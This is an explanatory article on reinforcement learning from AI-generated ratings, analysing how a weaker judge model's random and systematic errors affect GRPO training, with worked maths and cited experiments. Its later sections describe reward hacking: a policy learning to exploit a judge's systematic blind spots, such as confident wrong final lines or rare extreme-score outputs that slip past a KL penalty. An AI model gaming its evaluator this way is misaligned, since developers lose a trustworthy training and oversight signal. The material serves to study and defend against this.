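# Reinforcement learning from AI-generated ratings: when a weaker judge improves a model and when it fails

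## How one language model's ratings can train another

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on another language model's ratings. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes several answers to a prompt. The other model, called the *judge*, rates them, and a training algorithm makes the policy more likely to write answers like the highly rated ones. Developers use RLAIF mainly for work that a program can't check, such as summaries, advice or long explanations. Arithmetic and code often don't need a judge, because a program can compare the result with an answer key or run a test.

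AI ratings are attractive largely because they are cheap. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on training from feedback, Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, and the price of one from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. A smaller judge is cheaper still, which raises the question of how weak a judge can be before the training stops working. The judge may not need to match the policy, the model being trained, because the policy doesn't learn by copying the judge's answers, a method that seldom makes a student better than its teacher. Instead, the judge ranks answers that the policy wrote, and it can do this tolerably well without being able to write the best of them itself.

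The name "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful replies without using human labels for harm. They showed a feedback model two replies to the same prompt along with one of 16 written principles, and the model picked the less harmful reply. From 182,831 such choices, mixed with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, they trained a second model to score replies and used its scores as the reward for training the assistant. Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful, but with too much training it could become harsh or pad its replies with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues thought that AI supervision might extend to very capable systems if the supervisor's ability could grow in proportion to that of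 the model it supervises, a condition that training with a weaker judge does not meet.

### From ratings to an update

A common algorithm for turning ratings into training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Groups of 8 or 16 are usual, though *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
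2. The judge rates each answer, and the rating becomes that answer's reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. Every token (word fragment) of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable in its place, every token of an answer with a negative advantage becomes less probable, and a larger advantage gives a larger push.

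The changed policy then writes the next group of responses. Many training runs also discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of that change.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. One problem asks how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave this answer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, high enough to count as an acceptance.

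Suppose the policy writes eight answers to this problem, and two reach the correct answer, 41. The judge gives 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and its only mistake is accepting one answer of 31. The group then has three rewards of 1 and five of 0, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. An accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77.

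| Answers | Verdict | Advantage | Advantage under a faultless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right answers (41) | accept | +1.29 each | +1.73 each |
| The fluent wrong answer (31) | accept, by mistake | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Five other wrong answers | reject | −0.77 each | −0.58 each |

The wrongly accepted answer gets as strong a push as each right one, but the round as a whole still favours right answers. The two right answers together receive +2.58 and the six wrong ones together −2.58, compared with +3.46 and −3.46 under a faultless judge. One false acceptance in a group of eight has reduced the net push towards right answers by about a quarter. Because every token of an answer shares one advantage, it has also made the policy more likely to write both the sound first steps of that solution and the bad addition at the end.

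### Harsh judges, lenient judges and silent groups

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the effect of a judge's overall harshness or leniency. On a scale from 1 to 10, a harsh judge might give right answers a 4 and wrong ones a 2, while a lenient judge gives them 9 and 7. Both produce the same advantages, because a constant added to every reward in the group raises the mean by the same amount and cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences of scale, so a judge that gave 9 and 3 would again produce the same advantages. The update depends only on how the ratings differ within the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for accept-or-reject verdicts, the update on a prompt is exactly a single contrast between accepted and rejected answers, multiplied by the group's standard deviation.

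A judge that gives only accept-or-reject verdicts cannot be uniformly harsh, because it cannot take the same amount off every answer. Being harsher only raises its cut-off for acceptance. If the judge in the example had accepted just one of the two right answers and nothing else, that answer would have received +2.65 and the other seven, including the second right answer, −0.38 each. Training would still favour right answers overall, but less efficiently. A judge harsh enough to reject all eight answers, or lenient enough to accept them all, gives them identical scores, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

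Such silent groups are common even when the marking is perfect. If each answer has probability *p* of passing, the answers in a group of *G* all pass or all fail with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. When the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight are silent. Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% over a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates. A judge that gives nearly every answer top marks makes silent groups more common.

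Researchers disagree more about dividing by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to groups in which the verdicts barely differ, so a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving it out puts less weight on hard questions where a few answers succeed among many failures. But when the judge is fallible, the extra weight can also go to a wrong answer. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest that accept-or-reject verdicts can produce in a group of eight, and the group contains no right answer to offset it.

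### Pairs, scores and rubrics

One way to use the judge's ratings is to train a reward model on them. In *Constitutional AI*, the judge labelled pairs of answers beforehand, and a reward model trained on those labels, rather than the judge, scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used the same design for summaries. The judge read a text and two candidate summaries, and the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2", such as 0.6 and 0.4, served as the label. The reward model learned to score each summary on its own in a way that matched these preferences.

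With this method, the reward model goes out of date during training. It learned from answers the policy wrote before training, and the policy's answers look less like those as it changes. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried direct scoring, in which the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. This requires running the judge on every answer, but the judge always rates the policy's current answers. In their tests, direct scoring did at least as well as using a reward model, and even a judge the same size as the policy improved it. Direct scoring does not correct the judge's own blind spots, however, and the judge usually stays frozen during training.

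A rubric lists the criteria a judge should use for a particular prompt, which a single score leaves unspecified. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and softer principles about clarity and engaging language. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had their judge assess one criterion at a time and combined its verdicts by weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, an answer that met the first and third criteria would earn 6 points out of 9.

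Scoring a response on several specific criteria is appealing with a small judge because "Does the response name exactly five artifacts?" is easier to answer than "How good is this response?" Adding up several scores also allows more possible totals than a single verdict, so fewer groups of responses should tie, though some still do. When Xie and colleagues compared judges of different sizes, the larger ones gave more saturated scores, bunched at an end of the scale, which reduced the differences within each group that GRPO relies on.

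### Why the judge need not be able to write the answers

The judge rates the policy's answers but doesn't have to write any itself. Training can work only if the policy already sometimes writes good answers and the judge rates those above the bad ones more often than the reverse.

The policy often produces some right answers for the judge to find. In Wang's experiments, the smallest policy, with half a billion parameters, got about 22% of its sampled answers right at the start of training. If all problems were equally hard, 86% of its groups of eight answers would contain at least one right answer. The real share is lower because problems differ in difficulty, but the judge still has plenty of right answers to find. If the policy never solves a particular problem, even a perfect judge can't find a right answer to it.

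The argument for using a model as a judge is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that the term covers several things: many computational puzzles are hard to solve but quick to check, people recognise facts, such as names, more easily than they recall them, and readers can admire prose they could never write. To study the factual gap, they taught eight open models invented facts, such as made-up cures for made-up diseases, and tested them throughout training. In each case, the models could tell a true statement of the fact from a false one before they could supply the fact themselves. At some stages, they checked statements with accuracy well above chance but produced almost no correct answers.

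In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters to prefer valid Hamiltonian cycles to invalid ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the model ranked the valid cycle higher 99.3% of the time, but it did not produce a single correct cycle when asked to generate one.

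Both experiments favour the judge, though. Razin and colleagues trained theirs on labelled examples of the exact task, and checking a cycle is mechanical. Checking a maths solution without an answer key can take nearly as much work as solving the problem again. In the factual experiments, models trained further on a changed fact gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so as judges they would approve outdated answers along with current ones.

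Judging answers well depends partly on being able to do the task. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had to pick the better of two answers. Those that solved more problems also judged better, but the models still misjudged between 15% and 35% of the problems they could solve. All of them judged at around 95% accuracy once the prompt included the correct answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models mark single answers across 21 tasks and also found that better solvers were better judges on average. However, the link between solving and judging individual questions was weak after allowing for whether the marked answer was right.

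The two results are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Skill at a task predicts which model will be the better judge overall, but not whether a given verdict is sound.

Judges become less accurate on questions beyond their own ability. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a test in which a large model compared two answers by a smaller one, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The large model chose the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could improve its own answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time on queries where it needed feedback to improve. Guessing would give 50%. The test assumes that feedback makes an answer better, which may not always be true, but a judge with 72.2% accuracy on questions beyond its ability can still provide a useful training signal for a policy.

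### Three meanings of "weaker"

"Weaker judge" can mean a judge that has fewer parameters than the policy, succeeds less often at the task, or is poor at telling good answers from bad. The usual measure of how well a judge tells them apart is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A judge can be much smaller than the policy it trains and still be nearly as good at the task. Wang paired a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a judge about 0.39 times its size. On held-out problems, the judge solved 58.5% and the policy 61%. The small judge's AUC on the policy's answers was 0.702. A judge of the policy's own size, from another model family, scored 0.677, and one from a third family with twice the policy's parameters scored 0.697. These gaps are small and Wang gives no margin of error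 for them, so they do not show that the small judge was better, but they do show that parameter count is a poor guide to judging ability across families. Within one family, AUC rose with size, from 0.677 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.808 at 3 billion and 0.873 at 7 billion.

A judge's AUC also depends on which policy's answers it rates. The judge that scored 0.677 on the larger policy's answers scored 0.740 on those of the half-billion-parameter policy, and every judge that Wang tried on both policies did worse on the larger one. A better policy's mistakes seem to be harder to spot, so a judge's AUC may fall as training improves the policy.

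How researchers read a model's verdict also matters. Xie and colleagues compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model's verdicts on science rubrics with GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.44 when the model wrote its verdict as text and 0.84 when a small classifier read the verdict from the model's internal activations. The classifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so the higher figure partly reflects a much larger model, but most of the improvement came from changing how the verdict was read.

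### Random and systematic errors

The AUC measures how many errors a judge makes but not what kind, and the kind matters a great deal for training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from a model have little noise and more bias. People disagree with each other and with themselves, whereas a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and related models tend to make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between two different kinds of rubric judge, including judges from different vendors, so adding a second judge may correct fewer errors than one would hope.

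For training purposes, a judge's error is random if nothing in the answer makes it more likely. For example, the judge might accept the wrong total of 31 today and reject it tomorrow. Over many groups of answers, such errors favour no particular kind of wrong answer, and training still favours right answers as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Some systematic biases also count as random in this sense. Lee and colleagues found that judges, especially small ones, favour an answer because of its position in a pair, but the model being trained doesn't control that position and so can't learn to exploit the bias.

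Random errors by the judge slow the policy's learning, but a systematic error, one triggered by something the policy can put into its answers, teaches it the wrong thing. If the judge always accepts a confident solution with a wrong last line, every group of answers that contains one pushes the policy towards writing more of them. The judge's scores can then rise while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) documents this effect.

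## Mathematical analysis of random rating errors

A judge's mistakes weaken the update, as the single false acceptance in the drawing problem did. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of such mistakes on GRPO training. In this model, random errors change only the speed of learning, not where training ends, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

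This analysis covers a single prompt. Each answer is either good or bad, and the judge rates it 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The judge's errors are random, so the chance of acceptance depends only on whether the answer is good.

### Youden's J

Two rates describe such a judge. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers it accepts. The difference between them is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

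J = TPR − FPR

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0, whether it accepts 10% of each or 90%. A negative J means that the judge accepts bad answers more often than good ones.

A judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones has J = 0.4, which is mediocre but realistic. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the AUC equals (1 + J)/2 when ties count as half, so this judge's AUC is 0.70, about the same as Wang's small judge achieved with graded scores.

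Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute for J. Suppose that 95 of a policy's 100 answers are wrong. A judge that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but it accepts 0% of both the good and the bad answers, so J = 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. The judge with J = 0.4 accepts 4 of the 5 good answers and rejects 57 of the 95 bad ones, so it can train the policy even though it is only 61% accurate.

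### The advantage gap

The next step is to find how strongly GRPO favours good answers when the judge has a given J. Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that are bad. The average reward, *q*, is then

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − Jp

Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantages are

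- for a good answer, (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ
- for a bad answer, (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a gap of J/σ.

With half the answers bad, the example judge gives an average reward of 0.6. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, and the gap is 0.4/0.49, or about 0.82. A perfect judge would give an average reward of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gap of 2. Training with the example judge is therefore about 41% as fast as training with a perfect judge at this point.

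These figures describe very large groups of answers. In a group of eight, the update varies by chance around the average, and Rad and colleagues show that this variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

### How the share of bad answers changes

The gap determines how fast bad answers disappear. Let *z* be the policy's internal score for giving a bad answer, which a standard formula turns into the probability *p*. GRPO's average push on *z* is −p(1 − p) × J/σ. The factor p(1 − p) is there because the update works by contrast, and there is little to contrast when nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad. A small change in *z* then changes *p* by p(1 − p) times as much, since probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to shift. Multiplying the two, with η for the learning rate and *t* for training time, gives

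dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive as long as the policy gives some good and some bad answers, so the sign of J determines whether the share of bad answers rises or falls. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero. If J is zero, the share only drifts randomly because of sampling. If J is negative, the share rises until nearly every answer is bad.

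This is the argument for what Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". Training with a judge of J = 0.1 reaches the same end point as training with a perfect judge, but takes longer.

How much an imperfect judge slows training depends on the stage of training. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That is about right when half the answers are bad, but their equation implies that the slowdown grows as the share of bad answers falls. With the example judge, cutting that share from 50% to 10% takes about 2.8 times as long as with a perfect judge, and cutting it from 50% to 1% takes about 5.7 times as long.

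Near the end of training, a perfect judge accepts almost every answer, so σ shrinks, and dividing by it strengthens the push against the few remaining bad answers. The example judge still rejects a fifth of the good answers, which keeps σ at about 0.4. The share of bad answers then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², so a tenfold cut in errors late in training takes about ten times as much training instead of about three. In the model, this judge's errors slow training without changing its final result ("rate, not fate"), but for someone with a fixed budget, slow training may be little better than failed training.

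In the full version of the model, good and bad answers each come in several recurring types, such as different ways of solving a problem. The sign of J still determines whether good answers come to dominate. The good type that was most common at the start displaces the other good types, so the policy loses variety even under a perfect judge. The remaining bad answers spread evenly across the bad types, which slows their removal.

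### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, using 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with a set of tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to imitate judges with chosen error rates. Each run used groups of eight answers and lasted 1,410 updates, with no KL penalty. They repeated every condition five times and measured the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved at the first attempt. That share was about 12.8% before training.

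| Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | J | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The policy switches from improving to getting worse at the point the theory predicts. A judge that rejects 70% of correct programs still improves the policy, while one that is slightly worse than chance nearly destroys it. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this collapse may be partly due to the set-up. A failing policy may write longer answers, the software gives zero to any answer that exceeds the length limit, and those extra rejections can lower J further.

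Of the two judges with J = 0.3, the strict one, which never accepts a wrong program, did better than the lenient one, which never rejects a correct program. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-training rates of 1/t and 1/t², but those rates favour the lenient judge, so they can't explain the result.

The advantage gap explains it better. At the start, about 87% of answers were wrong and the strict judge accepted very few, which made σ small and the gap large, at 1.55. The lenient judge's gap was 0.68. With groups of only eight, the difference shrinks because the strict judge often rejects the whole group, but its gap is still larger, at about 0.75 compared with 0.60. On prompts that the policy mostly gets right, the same calculation favours the lenient judge. J therefore determines the direction of learning, but learning speed can differ considerably between two judges with the same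 J, and strictness helps most on hard problems.

The experiment can't settle the claim about the end point, because the noisier runs were still behind after 1,410 updates, which would be expected whether or not they eventually caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested for catching up directly, using two smaller models on school maths, and found that the accuracy gap persisted with much more computation. This is evidence against eventual catch-up but doesn't refute it, because the extra computation was used to generate more answers per prompt. According to the theory, that makes updates less variable but doesn't increase the average progress per update.

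Random errors also slowed learning in most other experiments with injected noise, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. The survey lists exceptions in both directions, including a Llama model that collapsed at a noise level equivalent to J = 0.4 and a Qwen model that improved on purely random rewards.

### A KL penalty changes the end point

"Rate, not fate" also assumes that nothing limits how far the policy can move. Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, the end point depends on J. The policy stops changing when the push from the rewards balances the pull from the penalty, and rewards from a weaker judge give a smaller push.

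Suppose that half the answers are bad at the start and the penalty's coefficient is a tenth of the learning rate. With the penalty added to the equation, a perfect judge reduces the share of bad answers to about 7%. The example judge, with J = 0.4, reduces it to about 20%, and further training doesn't help. When J is negative, the penalty stops the policy short of complete collapse, but training still makes the policy worse.

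### Averaging over votes

Training already averages over a great many verdicts, but a developer can go further and ask for several on each answer.

Suppose each vote is right 60% of the time, on good and bad answers alike, so J = 0.2. If nine votes err independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time and J rises to 0.47. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves. If votes are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of votes grows.

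A lenient judge can violate the second condition. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. Because it is wrong about bad answers more than half the time, taking the majority of nine votes raises that error rate to 73%. The majority also accepts 99.9% of good answers, but J still falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

Using the average vote instead of the majority verdict as the reward avoids this problem. For the judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, averaging nine independent votes keeps the difference of 0.4 between good and bad answers while cutting σ from 0.49 to 0.25. The advantage gap rises from 0.82 to 1.60, 80% of what a perfect judge provides.

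All of these results assume independent votes, but votes from language models are far from independent. When a judge misreads a problem, asking it again usually produces the same misreading. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between the errors of repeated votes by the same model. For models in the Qwen3 family, it was between 0.944 and 0.972, where 0 would mean independence and 1 identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation ρ among *n* votes into an effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Nine votes with a correlation of 0.944 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes.

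Panels of different models do somewhat better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred human annotators had labelled each item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected under independence.

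At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli's task differs from rating a policy's answers, but a test on choosing the better of two responses gave a similar effective number. Averaging removes errors caused by a judge's inconsistency, but these seem to be a small part of most judges' errors.

### Error rates that differ between prompts

J in the equation is measured on a single prompt, because GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. Tests of a judge usually pool its verdicts over many prompts, and the pooled J can be badly misleading.

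Suppose that half the prompts are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A judge accepts every answer to an easy prompt and rejects every answer to a hard one. Overall, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so its pooled J is a high 0.8. But its J on each prompt is 0, and the policy learns nothing because all the answers in a group get the same rating.

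Real judges have a milder form of this fault. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check each other's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The judges recognised correct answers less often as the problems became harder. Many of them solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the answer they were judging, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected correct answers.

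The judges did worse than chance on hard verbal reasoning problems, and Zhou and colleagues explain how this can happen. If a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one, it rejects every right answer, so its true-positive rate is 0. If the policy's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the judge accepts the half that match its own choice, so its false-positive rate is 0.5 and J is −0.5. This didn't happen in maths, because two models seldom arrive at the same wrong number by accident.

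A judge like that could have J = 0.6 on four-fifths of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest. Its average J would be 0.38, but according to the equation, the policy would get worse on the remaining fifth. The effect in practice is harder to predict because a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Progress on easy prompts might carry over to hard ones, or errors learned on hard prompts might spread to easy ones. Rad and colleagues treat each prompt separately, so their analysis leaves out these effects.

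Errors cluster by prompt even when a program marks the answers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight maths answers, marked by programs that compare each answer with a key. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight verdicts worth about 1.7 independent ones. This may be partly because some prompts are harder than others, and partly because answers to one prompt share a format, such as a fraction or a square root, that the program misreads. Sampling more answers to the same prompt therefore averages out the errors less than the simple theory suggests.

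### Error rates that change during training

The equation gives only the direction and speed at each moment, so J can change over time. The conclusion that every judge with a positive J leads to the same end point holds only if J stays positive.

J often seems to fall as the policy improves. Wang's judges did worse on the answers of a better policy, and Zhou and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the judge had accepted every right answer from both, its J would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.17. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, which a judge can spot. Strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently, so the finished solution looks sound.

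If J reaches zero while a fifth of the answers are still wrong, learning stops there. If J would turn negative beyond that point, the policy can't get past it, because any further improvement makes the judge misleading and training undoes the gain. The judge's errors then determine the policy's final accuracy, even though they are random at every moment.

How often this happens is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues compared different models and didn't follow one policy through training, and Rad and colleagues kept the error rates fixed. A developer can check for this by measuring J on the policy's current answers from time to time instead of only once at the beginning.

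### Prompts that the policy never answers correctly

When every answer to a prompt is bad, *p* = 1 and the factor (1 − p)² is zero, so the equation gives no progress however good the judge is. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen ways of reasoning the policy already has but can't reliably create new ones.

On such a prompt, a fallible judge still accepts a few wrong answers. Because it accepts them at random, without favouring one over another, their effects on training cancel on average and add only noise.

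Prompts close to this limit are common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the policy failed all eight attempts at 823 of 5,584 maths training problems, or about 15%. It would presumably have solved some of these with more attempts, and a small chance of success is enough for training to begin, though very slowly. With the example judge, a prompt on which 1% of answers are good improves about 640 times more slowly than one on which half are. With a perfect judge, the factor is about 130.

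Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task in which a model has to find a path through a network and initially never succeeds. They tried methods that reward partial progress, encourage varied answers or assign credit more precisely, but the model did not start learning with any of them. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. The model learned on the easier versions until it sometimes solved the hard one, and ordinary training could then proceed.

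*POPE* (2026) reports that when easier problems are mixed in, what a model learns from them can fail to guide it on hard ones, or even interfere with learning them. Encouraging more random word choices didn't help either. The share of hard problems with no right answer in eight attempts was about the same as with ordinary training.

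## Mathematical analysis of systematic rating errors

To analyse systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit, researchers usually split the judge's score in two:

score = quality + error

A judge's score is the sum of quality, which the developer wants but can't observe directly, and the judge's error, which can be positive or negative. Training uses only the score, so its benefit depends on how much of a high score usually comes from quality.

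### How much of a high score is quality

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean then has an expected quality only 2 points above it, because quality and error are equally good explanations for the high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

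expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of any gain in score is real.

Such a judge is still useful. Suppose quality and the judge's error both have variance 1, and the judge picks the best of 100 answers. On average, its pick's score is about 3.5 above the mean and its pick's quality is about 1.8 above the mean. A perfect judge's pick would average 2.5 above the mean in quality. Stronger selection always raises expected quality in this model, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, errors of this kind can't explain training runs in which quality eventually falls.

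*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate the real share of a gain to a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two answers. Under these assumptions, equal variances correspond to an accuracy of 75%. Only about a fifth of any gain in score is real at 65% accuracy, compared with about nine-tenths at 90%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The results change if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The table compares two judges whose errors, like quality, have variance 1. One judge's errors are normally distributed, and the other's follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1.

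| Answers selected | Mean quality, normal errors | Mean quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Score above 5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Score above 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Score above 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

If rating errors are normally distributed, an answer that scores 10 most likely has a quality of about 5 and an error of about 5, whereas if they are heavy-tailed, it most likely has ordinary quality and a huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that as the score required for selection rises, the expected quality of the selected answers returns to the average for all answers. The proof assumes that error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does.

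In the first row of the table, where selection is mild, the judge with heavy-tailed errors looks as good as the other one, so a test under mild selection may not reveal the difference between them.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies.

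### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often use a KL penalty to keep a policy from producing answers that fool the judge. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty fails when the scores are heavy-tailed.

Suppose that a share 1/*t*³ of the starting policy's answers score above *t*, so one in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy could write such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behave exactly as before. This would raise its average score by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.013 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Always picking the better of two answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. If the new policy instead wrote answers scoring above a million one time in a million, its average score would rise by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats.

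If the share of answers above *t* fell exponentially, as e^(−*t*), the same shift would produce a KL divergence of about 1 nat, however rare the target answers were. In general, when the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. If quality isn't heavy-tailed, a policy that close to the starting policy has about the same average quality, so the penalty allows a huge gain in score with almost no gain in quality.

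The theorem's assumptions are mild. The reward must depend only on the finished text, as it usually does for language models, and its average under the starting policy must be finite. Error and quality don't have to be independent. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, possibly with real gains in quality. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target.

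The problem can't occur in its strict form when scores are bounded. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 can't overrate one by more than 9 points, whereas a trained reward model's scores usually have no upper limit. GRPO also limits the effect of an extreme score, because dividing by the standard deviation caps the advantage of a single outlier in a group of eight at +2.65.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers much more strongly. In the example above, where the policy made one-in-a-billion answers a million times more common, the KL divergence is 0.013 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 6.9 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the possible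 gain in score finite even with heavy tails. Part of their test used rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed.

### Light-tailed errors can still cause trouble

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not appear to have heavy tails. The researchers used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. Their search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

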